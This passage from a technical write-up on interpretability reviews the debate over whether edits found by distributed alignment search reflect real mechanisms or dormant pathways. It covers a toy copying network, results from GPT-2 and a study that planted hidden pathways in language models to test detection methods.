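An experimenter can also mislabel a real signal in the causal model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, trained a direction in GPT-2 XL on one pair of facts at a time, for example to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such a direction fits a causal model that simply returns the answer from the source input, so it need not represent a landmark's location. They recommend training on many facts and testing on others. Failure on the new facts shows only that the direction does not represent location in general.

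### Whether a successful edit used the normal pathway

The two papers disagree more broadly about what a successful edit shows, and this affects how to interpret a failed check. A single edit may succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use. If a joint edit then fails, the failure may be due to that pathway and may be weak evidence of how the network normally handles the variables.

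Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third activation plus twice the second. Only the third activation carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero on real inputs.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, replacing the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. An edit along the direction halfway between the first two activations also gives an output of 5, because it changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The first activation supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns it into a change in the output. An orthogonal map can therefore create a false effect even with a single direction.

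Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, the task with two names. They trained one direction to represent the order of the names in the hidden activations of an MLP, a part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that the next relevant components ignore and repeated the edit.

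The table shows how much the edits reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The last column shows how often the edit made the model choose the wrong name, which was the goal.

| What the edit replaces | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
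| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the ignored part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation does not reduce the preference at all. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the edit activates a dormant pathway. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it less likely that the trained MLP represents the order of the names. They consider it possible, but less plausible, that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out.

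Wu and colleagues reply that an edit that changes only 4.2% of the answers has found nothing, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the examples right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the smaller shift still matters, because several components contribute to the answer and three with similar effects could together change it. Both positions are reasonable, but IIA uses the reply's standard.

The reply also argues that the test for ignored parts can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the third activation alone is clearly the right direction. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that intervening on this new direction, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, gives an output of only 1.8.

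This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than before. The original test rescales it to length 1, and the edit then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works.

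The broader objection is sound, however, because real inputs can vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the network uses may have an ignored part. The two sides also agree on the main practical result. Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast between the residual stream, with an IIA of about 70%, and the MLP, with 4%, and Makelov and colleagues recommend using the residual stream.

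Neither paper could check its conclusions against a known pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this possible by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an edit could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful edits depended on them.

DAS often found these hidden pathways. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", when the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful edits relied mainly on them. In this task, successful edits that used hidden pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than other successful edits were. Measuring an edit's distance from natural activations at the edited layer is therefore a poor way to tell whether it uses a hidden pathway.

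Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They limited each later neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying the wrong pathways when those pathways pushed neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination of values was unusual, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

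An experimenter could apply the same limits after a failed isolation or joint test. If the unwanted changes disappear while the intended one remains, unusual activity in later layers probably caused the failure. If the intended change disappears too, the original success is also in doubt.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry this information. Such hidden pathways therefore seem rare in the smaller models, but the test could have missed any that keep each neuron within its normal range.
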